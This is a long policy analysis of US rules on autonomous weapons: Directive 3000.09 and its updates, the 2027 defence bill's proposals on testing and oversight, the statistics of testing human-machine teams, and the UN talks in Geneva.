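Some of these exclusions are obvious, since an unguided bomb cannot select a target. The exclusion of mines is stranger, because a landmine detonates without an operator deciding that it should.

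The table applies the directive to the systems that people have called human-machine teams. The entries are readings of the text, not Pentagon rulings.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilots, carrier-landing software, Auto GCAS | No | They fly the aircraft and do not select or attack targets |
| Reconnaissance swarm | No | It is unarmed |
| Wingman carrying only sensors | No | It is unarmed |
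| Wingman carrying missiles | Yes | It is semi-autonomous if an operator selects every target |
| Armed swarm | Yes | Its category depends on who selects the targets |
| Patriot | Yes | It is operator-supervised in automatic mode, and apparently exempt from senior review |
| Maven | Apparently not | It is software that helps people choose targets, not a weapon |

The exclusions therefore put most kinds of human-machine teaming outside the directive, and probably most of the people involved, since Maven alone has more than 100,000 users. This hardly matters for flying aids, because airworthiness authorities already check them and they don't select targets.

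It matters much more for reconnaissance swarms and Maven, because their mistakes can determine what a weapon hits. Under the directive's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets and present them to operators. If a launcher's own computer does this, the directive's rules on testing and displays apply to that computer. If Maven does the same job on a separate machine and a person passes the chosen target to the launcher, the rules apparently cover the launcher but not Maven, even though both arrangements could cause the same wrongful strike.

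The law of war and the Pentagon's general principles on AI still apply to anyone who uses excluded systems. But these systems are exempt from a specific duty to test target selection under realistic conditions and to show operators clearly what the machine is doing.

### A munition before and after an update

A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area and then crashes into a target. Suppose an operator sees a radar truck on the munition's video and selects it. The munition follows the truck, dives and explodes. Under the directive, the munition is semi-autonomous even if it loses its radio link during the dive, because a person chose the truck.

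The manufacturer then sends out a software update. The operator can now draw a box on a map, and the munition will attack any radar truck of a given model that it finds inside. The wings, camera and warhead are the same, but the munition has become an autonomous weapon because the operator now selects a type of target rather than a specific group of targets.

| What the munition does | Category | Senior approval needed? |
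| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes the truck that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Strikes one truck in a particular convoy that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Searches an area and strikes any truck of a given model | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Does the same, but the operator can stop the attack | Operator-supervised, and so autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

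The directive explicitly covers autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones, so the manufacturer cannot rely on the munition's years of safe service. A weapon with both autonomous and non-autonomous modes also needs approval, so keeping the old mode as an option does not exempt it. Adding an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised, but the defensive exemptions would not cover it because it searches for targets rather than protecting something from attack.

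The update also changes what testers must do. The directive refers to a weapon's "operating states" and to a matrix describing how it can move from one state to another. Before the update, the munition could move from searching to following a target only after the operator selected one. Now it can make that move by itself. This kind of change may require testers to repeat operational trials of the whole weapon. A smaller update, such as one that saves battery power, would still need tests to confirm that it had not weakened critical safety features.

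After officials approve the new version, a further change needs another senior review if it makes the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. An example shows why a change of surroundings should count even when the code stays the same. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of radar trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for them.

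| Place | Radar trucks | Other vehicles | Radar trucks correctly identified | Other vehicles misidentified | Share of identifications that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military zone | 5 | 195 | 4.75 | 3.9 | 45% |
| Edge of a city | 2 | 498 | 1.9 | 9.96 | 84% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect. The same software would be wrong nearly twice as often at the edge of the city, only because there are more ordinary vehicles there to misidentify. An approval based on tests in the military zone would be little evidence of how safe the munition was in the city.

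The directive's standard for human judgment is vague, but this part deals sensibly with the problem that a wingman's software can change while its airframe stays the same. Much still depends on how "substantially" is interpreted, because a programme manager who thinks a change is small has little reason to ask for a second review.

### The 2023 revision

The U.S. Department of Defense's original directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was due to expire in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it or certified it as current. According to Kahn, Pentagon directives routinely had expiry dates, but Human Rights Watch misread the 2012 policy as a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and the misunderstanding helped to start the international campaign for a ban.

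The revision took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that it expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review. The revision also created a working group to advise the senior officials and the armed services. Kahn considered the new references to AI important because the 2012 version had not clearly distinguished AI from autonomy. Weapons that use AI now have to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and testers have to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapons' algorithms with new data. The revision also made explicit that an old weapon needs review if a modification makes it autonomous.

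The revision kept the same basic approach. A Pentagon official called it "a clarification, not a major change" in a U.S. Department of Defense article, and Horowitz told reporters that the approval requirements had not changed. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon wanted to make autonomous weapons easier to deploy by clarifying the process. That is compatible with Kahn's more favourable view, because a developer who knows which forms to file will probably get a weapon approved sooner but will also find it harder to claim ignorance of the review.

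Human Rights Watch pointed out that in the revised directive the Pentagon had replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will", which suggests only that something is certain to happen. An official told campaigners that the change was unintentional. The revised text also omits the 2012 sentence about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft that lose their communications. However, a drone designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would still need senior approval, because it would have an autonomous mode.

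### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, which made the deadline 3 September, and to review it every year.

The memorandum gives little detail about what should change. The Pentagon must adopt AI deliberately, its AI systems must "respect the chain of command", and the update must fit the memorandum's wider policy. That policy is to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while making sure that AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also calls for contracts that prevent companies from switching off or altering systems that troops depend on. Fear that a company could do this was behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum sets no standard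 for human judgment and suggests no new definitions of autonomous weapons.

Its definition of controllability could still have large effects, depending on how the Pentagon applies it. People must be able to monitor a controllable system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Applying that to every munition in flight would rule out weapons that hunt for targets without a radio link, because nobody could monitor or correct them. If engineers could meet the requirement by correcting the software between missions, it would add little to the existing rule on reprogramming.

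Members of Congress disagreed on how urgent the update was. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast and that removing people from decisions would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said a new policy could be outdated within six months. A yearly review would help with the problem Rounds described, but developers of a weapon that takes four years to build could get their first approval under one set of definitions and face a different set before fielding.

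No public record of an updated directive had emerged by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. By law it must tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so legislators may learn of an update before the public does. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to American policy.

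The Pentagon has moved quickly to reorganise its drone forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memo of 30 November that calls for a new command for drones and robots to begin work by 1 October 2027. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". It is unclear where such a command would fit in the 2023 directive, which makes the armed services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons, and other commands mainly responsible for using them properly. If the new command is to develop its own drones, the update should make clear who has to test them.

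### Whether to change the definitions

Tan argued in Just Security that the Pentagon should keep its three categories but clarify how they apply. Tan was concerned that people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "lethal autonomous weapon" interchangeably. Contractors describe their products in whatever terms help them win contracts, and voters and legislators cannot tell what they are being asked to accept. Replacing the categories would add to this confusion by introducing another set of terms.

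Tan gives the example of a drone swarm that sets out to attack a particular formation of tanks. The tanks were spotted 20 minutes earlier and have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and who would be responsible if it broke the law of war while doing so.

The directive already answers more of this than Tan acknowledged. If reconnaissance drones have followed each tank throughout, the swarm is still attacking the group that the operator selected. If nobody has followed them, tanks moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The swarm would then be attacking any tank it found in that area, and the glossary's definition of a specific group excludes general types of target. The requirement that a weapon stop or ask for more input when it cannot carry out the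 operator's intentions supports the same conclusion. But an officer in a hurry should not have to work this out from a glossary, so Tan is right to propose adding such cases to the text. This would take little work and could be done at the yearly review.

Bondar and Mande, at CSIS, proposed a larger change. They would define an autonomous weapon system to include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands munitions. They noted that the existing definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, yet people still apply it mainly to drones and missiles. As software takes over combining sensor data, assigning targets and directing hundreds of drones, it will make the most important decision, which a review limited to the drones would miss. They also argued that their proposal fits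 the June memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of layers and requires the AI systems themselves to be controllable.

Their reasoning is persuasive for software that can order an attack by itself. If a program selects a target and sends a simple drone to hit it, it would be absurd to review only the drone. It is less clear how much else they wanted to include. Their definition would not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes its use, because a person approves each target. But they also wrote that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording would cover Maven, reconnaissance swarms and perhaps the software that schedules ammunition deliveries.

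The broader version would be hard to run with the existing review, because senior officials would face the same large number of software updates that wingmen may bring. Bondar and Mande also urge the United States, in the same paper, to start experimenting with autonomy now to keep up with Russia, so they were not trying to slow progress on autonomy.

Tan shared part of their concern, noting that future weapons may belong to a connected network in which most of the autonomy is outside the weapon itself. The directive's rules for semi-autonomous weapons suggest a compromise. These weapons avoid senior review because a person selects the target, but they must still pass realistic tests and have displays that operators can understand. The Pentagon could apply the same rules to targeting software that passes targets to a weapon, and require senior review only for software that can order an attack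 without a person's approval. Maven's developers would then have to test how often it mislabels a school or a tractor as a military target, but they would not need three senior officials to approve each new version.

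## Testing and monitoring rules in the 2027 US defence bill

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 whenever it chooses. In 2026, members of Congress tried to put parts of the directive into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, the annual act that authorises the Pentagon's programmes and sets policy for them. They also tried to use the act to add duties to test autonomous weapons and monitor them in use. The effect of these duties would depend on what can be learned from testing people and machines together.

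### Why a human-machine team is hard to test

Motley, at Brookings, imagined an operator who is told that her machine teammate is 90 per cent accurate. That figure could come from 1,000 trials in which the machine got all 900 clear-weather cases right and all 100 foggy ones wrong. It would then fail every time she used it in fog. If her unit moved to a coast that was foggy half the time, the machine's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent without any change to the software.

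Testers therefore need separate results for each condition. They also need to know what the machine does after it fails, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure. Motley asked whether a machine that cannot identify targets in bad weather would stop searching and follow another procedure, or keep searching forever because the condition for its next step is never met.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 uses, an army needs about 3,000 trials in a row without such an error. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* trials without an error would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which drops below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials. If the testers see one error, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

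The same formula shows how much some real tests could establish by themselves.

| Test | Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits the result, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail software on the X-62A | 14 | 19% |
| Auto GCAS, by autumn 2010 | 1,670 | 0.18%, or about 1 in 560 |
| The army's target in the example | 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The guardrail software presumably fails less than 19 per cent of the time, because its engineers also had simulations and a mathematical argument for why it should work. Software that recognises trucks has no comparable argument behind it, so its testers depend much more on the number of trials. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so three thousand successes in sunshine are almost no evidence that the software works in fog.

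Adding a person makes the sums less intuitive. Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time. Its operator catches half of its errors, but also wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases:

| | Operator accepts the answer | Operator overrides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine right (900 cases) | 855 right | 45 wrong |
| Machine wrong (100 cases) | 50 wrong | 50 right |

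The team is right in 905 cases, or 90.5 per cent, so the operator's checking has raised accuracy by half a percentage point. That figure understates the operator's value if the errors differ in seriousness. If every case is a proposed strike, the operator has prevented 50 wrongful strikes but also rejected 45 proper ones, a trade-off most commanders should accept.

If engineers raise the machine's accuracy to 95 per cent and the operator behaves as before, the team is right 92.75 per cent of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. In practice the operator would probably change too, overriding the machine less often but also catching fewer of its errors. Because a better machine does not always make a better team, as Motley pointed out, testers have to measure the pair again after an upgrade.

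Testing systems with human operators is slow. Motley noted that people, unlike machines, don't automatically record their performance, so somebody has to collect the data by hand from a representative range of users and situations. A simulator might run software 3,000 times overnight, but the same test would take 250 hours if each run involved an operator and lasted five minutes.

### When the software changes

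Test results apply to the version of the software tested. Motley warned that a learning system may change so much that earlier test results become meaningless, and that continuous testing would be expensive and slow.

Testing updated software is manageable when the manufacturer releases updates as numbered versions. Testers can rerun a fixed set of old cases on each version and repeat the trials with operators when the results change. Four updates a year, each with the full 250 hours of trials, would take 1,000 hours of operators' time. Software that keeps learning in the field is harder to test, because two drones that left the factory identical may behave differently after a month in different places, so there is no single version to test. An army can either switch off learning during operations or accept that its test results will gradually go out of date. Switching it off seems the sensible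 default for anything that helps to choose targets.

Old test cases also catch only the kinds of error that testers have already thought of. Other errors will be found during use, if somebody records what happens.

### What explanations add to oversight

Explainability is the extent to which a system can give its users an understandable and accurate reason for what it did. In Motley's example, a computer-vision system confuses two buildings and marks the wrong one for an airstrike. The wrong building happens to contain enemy fighters too, so the operators record a success. An accurate explanation would have exposed the error before the system repeated it on a building with no enemy fighters in it.

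Motley also argued that operators who don't understand a machine's decisions will trust it less and act more slowly, losing the speed that was the reason for buying it. That is probably true, but it makes explanations sound safer than they are. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, and an operator who finds the reason convincing may check the answer less, even though the reason is not a record of how the model produced it.

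An explanation can be accurate and still rest on wrong data. If software had explained why the girls' school in Minab was on a target list, the accurate explanation might have been that a database listed the building as military. An operator with five seconds per target would learn little from that. Explanations are probably more useful to testers and investigators, who have time to compare them with other evidence.

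Motley also argued that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because complex algorithms capture more of the world but are harder to explain. Motley gave no measurements, and the main example was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose 37th move in a 2016 match looked like a mistake but helped it win. The trade-off is plausible for image recognition, since nobody can write a short rule for what a truck looks like, but it is not a general law. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were rules that an engineer could read, and they were still wrong for Iraq. The trade-off has not been confirmed for the models of 2025 and 2026.

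A comparison of models for a human-machine team should include the operator. In an invented example, a simple model is right 88 per cent of the time, and its operator catches 70 per cent of its errors because its reasons are clear. A complex model is right 92 per cent of the time, but its operator catches only 30 per cent of its errors. If both operators wrongly override 5 per cent of correct answers, the team with the simple model is right 92 per cent of the time and the other team 89.8 per cent. A buyer could make the same comparison before deciding that explainability sacrifices too much accuracy.

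### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 10 June 2026 by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee had not tried to regulate this area before. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explained that the text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

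The bill also includes much of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. The next day, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive. The Pentagon could still rewrite the directive under Kelly's provision, but could not set weaker requirements than the law's, so Small Wars Journal went too far in writing that the provision would effectively override the president's order.

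The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still did not define it, but it did list things a system must have, which testers can check. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reported that section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. The section would therefore cover Maven, which the directive apparently leaves out.

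**Supervision and intervention.** Operators must be able to supervise a system, and there must be a way to intervene or end its use of force. Patriot crews could do both in 2003. Two further rules are more useful. Commanders and operators must "understand the operational context of the weapon system", and the Pentagon must train people to question, override or disengage military AI. Like the June memorandum's requirement that systems be controllable, these rules are hard to apply to a munition that searches for targets without a radio link. Its makers would have to argue that choosing the area and time limit beforehand is enough supervision.

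Systems need fail-safes that allow manual control. The standby setting on Patriot launchers was meant as such a safeguard, and it failed in 2003. Testers would have to confirm that a fail-safe's switch works and also try the fail-safe with ordinary crews under pressure.

Controllers must receive adequate data about what the system is doing. What counts as adequate depends on how many machines one person is watching. A pilot with one drone wingman may want to see its fuel, target and link status, but showing the same information for each of a hundred drones would make it hard to spot the one that has gone wrong.

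The bill requires systems to keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, that Maven, with help from xAI's chatbot Grok, was used to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. At that rate, about one target every three minutes, the records have to be made automatically. A computer can't simply write down the "logic" of a neural network, but if the system saved its software version, the input, the score it gave, the threshold and the operator's response, investigators could at least rerun the decision.

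Just Security mentioned reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Such a log could show whether a warning was on the screen and who dismissed it.

**Realistic testing.** The Pentagon's operational test office, which tries weapons with ordinary users in combat-like conditions, would have to make sure systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Liang also reported that the text would write the directive's existing review process into law. But the wording "sufficiently robust to minimize failures" does not set a threshold that systems must meet to pass.

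Two other senators were more specific. Elissa Slotkin would have let the Pentagon waive a ban on autonomous lethal force only if, among other conditions, a system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people. Testing this can take few trials when people make many errors. If trained operators are wrong 5 per cent of the time, 59 trials without an error are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the machine is better. A machine that is only slightly better would need far more trials. Maven would have fallen well short of the standard on the tank-recognition figures reported in 2024.

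U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* proposes a different improvement. According to Just Security, the bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and the machine interact. These requirements would fill the largest gap in a test that measures only how often software finds the enemy.

The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an **incident repository**. Near misses are valuable because they usually outnumber accidents. If a Patriot battery had wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew had held fire, a report might have reached the other batteries before one of them shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

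The usefulness of an incident repository will depend heavily on what counts as an incident. Just Security found that most of the Senate proposals concentrate on technical failures, and that few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a machine. The outdated record behind the Minab strike was not a software fault, so a repository designed to prevent such strikes could omit a similar one.

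The committee also wanted to ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Unlike Slotkin's bill, the committee's version had no waiver. In *The NDAA* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold pointed out that the Senate text does not deal directly with the directive's waivers for urgent cases, so it is unclear whether those waivers would remain lawful.

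Some of the clearest rules on changing software were elsewhere in the bill. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would have required the Pentagon to manage the versions of its AI agents and to set standards for evaluating their behaviour before and after deployment. These agents are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, including office work. The Pentagon would also have had to issue binding security standards by 15 December 2027, covering continuous monitoring of deployed agents and the correction of anomalous behaviour. It would make sense to hold targeting software to at least this standard.

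### The House version and earlier reporting duties

The House also wanted rules that covered more than weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that legislators were concerned about AI generating target lists and operational plans. Section 1524 of the House bill, proposed by Representative Sara Jacobs, required the Pentagon to update its directive to include AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, a description that fits Maven.

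| | Senate committee text | House text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the detailed rules | Congress sets many of them in law | The Pentagon, in an updated directive due within a year |
| Targeting software | Covered | Covered |
| Human control | Lists the abilities that operators must have | The update must address responsibility and intervention |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | The update must address testing and training |
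| Incidents | A repository of failures and near misses | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |

The main difference was therefore who would decide how strict the rules were. The House version would have left that to the Pentagon, which could have written strict rules or covered every heading in a few vague paragraphs. Another House provision, on doctrine for autonomous systems, required only "compliance with safety and legal requirements".

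Congress had already been adding reporting duties for three years, which Basumallik and colleagues set out:

- The act for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons for it.
- The act for 2025 requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.
- The act for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

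These duties require the Pentagon to inform the congressional defence committees, but not to make a weapon safer or tell the public anything. Basumallik and colleagues also found that the Pentagon need not send another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected period. They proposed requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date. These requirements would be simple to add, and there is little reason to object to them.

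The 2026 act also requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year, so Maven presumably qualifies. This threshold is convenient for administrators but a poor measure of danger, because it would exclude a target-selection tool used by 40 specialists even if its mistakes could kill many people.

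### What survived in December

The House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on 8 December. It authorises $1.141 trillion, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The bill was not yet law on 9 December.

As of that date, it is unconfirmed whether the Senate's sections 1647 and 1653, on autonomous weapons and human oversight, survived in whole or in part. It is also unconfirmed how much survived of the House's order to update the directive and both chambers' plans for recording incidents, if anything did. The requirements described above are therefore best read as proposals.

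Some provisions on testing did survive. The section list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes:

- section 212, on deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports
- section 217, on a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs
- section 218, on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes
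- section 225, on places to test small drones and train with them
- section 226, on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels.

The repository in section 217 is different from the Senate's incident repository. A House Armed Services Committee summary of an earlier version describes a central list of places where the military could test weapons, including universities and private companies. Such a list could shorten the wait for a test range, but it would not record what went wrong with a weapon in use.

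Section 218 has the same title as a section in the Senate bill. The title refers to improving an alternative pathway for testing, which could mean better tests, quicker ones or both.

### The test office's budget

Liang reported that the Senate text relied heavily on the operational test office, while the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the office also had to examine twice as many systems, it would have a sixth as much money for each.

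A cut of that size would not necessarily reduce safety by a sixth, because the armed services run many tests themselves and simulation is cheaper than flying. But trials with real operators are the hardest part of testing to automate, and an independent office has less reason than a programme manager to overlook a bad result. The cut was only a proposal in the budget request. Congress provides money through separate appropriations acts, and it is unconfirmed whether it has reversed the cut. Section 212 suggests that the negotiators expected the office to keep operating and publishing reports.

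### Whether the rules would slow fielding

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The argument has some merit. Pilots probably died because the Air Force was slow to field Auto GCAS, and thorough paperwork does not make a soldier without a working drone defence any safer.

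The argument is weaker for weapons that choose targets. The delay in fielding Auto GCAS mostly endangered the pilots it would have protected, but fielding targeting software too early puts part of the risk on civilians and allied aircrew, who had no say in the decision. Errors can also slow an army down, as when the 2003 shootdowns led to firing restrictions on Patriot units.

Supporters of the Senate text did not oppose military AI. Liang noted that the text urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed the review of AI models and the incident repository on behalf of ARI, which had separately proposed the five-second rule. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the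 final act.

Some of the proposed duties would cause more delay than others. Logs and incident reports mostly require storage and honest reporting, and a unit can produce them while it uses a system. Realistic trials take far longer. If every live trial of a munition cost $50,000, 3,000 trials would cost $150 million, which nobody would spend on each update. A sensible law would require records from every system that influences a strike, and reserve the longest trials for software that can attack without approval or that has changed how it identifies targets.

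Basumallik and colleagues suggested that Congress could make strict rules expire after one or two years, so that it would have to revisit them as the technology changed. A bad test would then be less likely to stay in law. But a weapon can take longer than two years to develop, and a contractor who disliked the rules might wait for them to lapse. Congress could avoid that by setting a fixed review date instead and keeping the rules in force until it replaces them.

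## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main attempt to write international rules for autonomous weapons is taking place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's members restrict one kind of weapon at a time by adding protocols, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

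### How the definition changed

Governments agreed in 2013 to hold UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. For years its members could not agree on which weapons they were discussing. Some governments meant weapons already in service, while others, including Britain under its earlier definition, meant machines that nobody had built.

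In 2023 the members asked the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but did not decide whether the instrument would be a binding treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and kept revising it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quoted the definition the group provisionally accepted in November 2024, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains a later version.

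| Version | What the weapon does without a person | How its parts are connected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Identifies "and/or" selects a target, and engages it | An "integrated combination" |
| December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages a target | A "functionally integrated combination" |
| September 2026 | Is capable of all three, in a way that kills someone | A combination "operating together" |

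Dropping "and/or" narrowed the definition. If a person marks twenty vehicles as hostile, and software decides which of them to attack and fires, the 2024 wording covers the weapon because the software selects and engages the targets. The later wording arguably does not, because a person identified them.

The group adopted the September version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, In den Bosch read out how the delegates understood it, according to an unofficial machine transcript published by the United Nations. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, so a drone that can attack on its own, but whose crew have orders to approve each target, could be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the group's definition.

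The two definitions nearly agree on groups of targets. The UN definition covers a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack name only a category of target and leave the weapon to find examples, but not if they choose a specific group themselves, such as a particular formation.

The phrase "operating together" may cause more trouble, as the lawyer Aurel Sari explained in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under the older drafts, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not "functionally integrated" with the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair, In den Bosch, said the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubted this, because the part that finds the target in a network of sensors, software and launchers may change from day to day, and nobody could list the weapon's components in advance. Sari's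 reading fits the words better, although governments that want a narrow treaty can now cite the chair's statement.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The text follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and set conditions for the others.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, described both tiers as they stood in a July draft. By its account, the draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, it required human judgement and control, and tests in realistic and varied conditions. A munition that hunts one model of military radar for 20 minutes in an empty desert would probably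 be in the regulated tier. Releasing the same munition over a city with no time limit might well break the prohibition.

This prohibition adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC therefore asked for two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. This rule would have covered the drones reportedly tested near Bakhmut, if they worked as their maker described.

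The other rule would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus full of soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. An earlier draft included this limit, but the delegates took it out.

Austria said after the September session that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the result fell well short of its hopes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the text weaker than the discussions behind it, but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

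### What the November conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with Russia holding up the talks in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). It ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Russia were among the military powers that opposed one (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The members instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. They will decide whether it is binding only when the drafting is finished.

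The table gives the main positions. The positions of China, Britain and Turkey come from their statements in September, before the conference. Russia's combines its statements from September and November. Most of these statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

| State | Position |
| --- | --- |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol |
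| United States | Voluntary norms |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | More rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone |
| Britain | A new mandate with broad support (it did not call for a treaty) |
| Turkey | A document recording common ground, with no treaty to follow |

JURIST reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of these states may be less firm in their support than others, but together they are a large majority. That was still not enough under the consensus rule.

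The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit, because the group's last mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not settle the remaining issues, and any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

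Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be much stricter because the most reluctant states would not take part in the negotiations, but it probably would not bind those states. Neither the United States nor Russia joined the earlier two treaties, and Russia has called discussing autonomous weapons in another forum counterproductive.

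### Three ways of setting the scope

The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. It chose this definition because the person who launches such a weapon may not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. Under the law, people are supposed to judge whether a particular attack is lawful, which is difficult if they do not know what they are attacking. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) similarly treats selection without a person as the central issue. The ICRC needs the second tier because its definition also covers old and simple weapons. Without that tier, a ban would include the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles.

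China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 position paper. A weapon would have to meet five conditions:

- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention through the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
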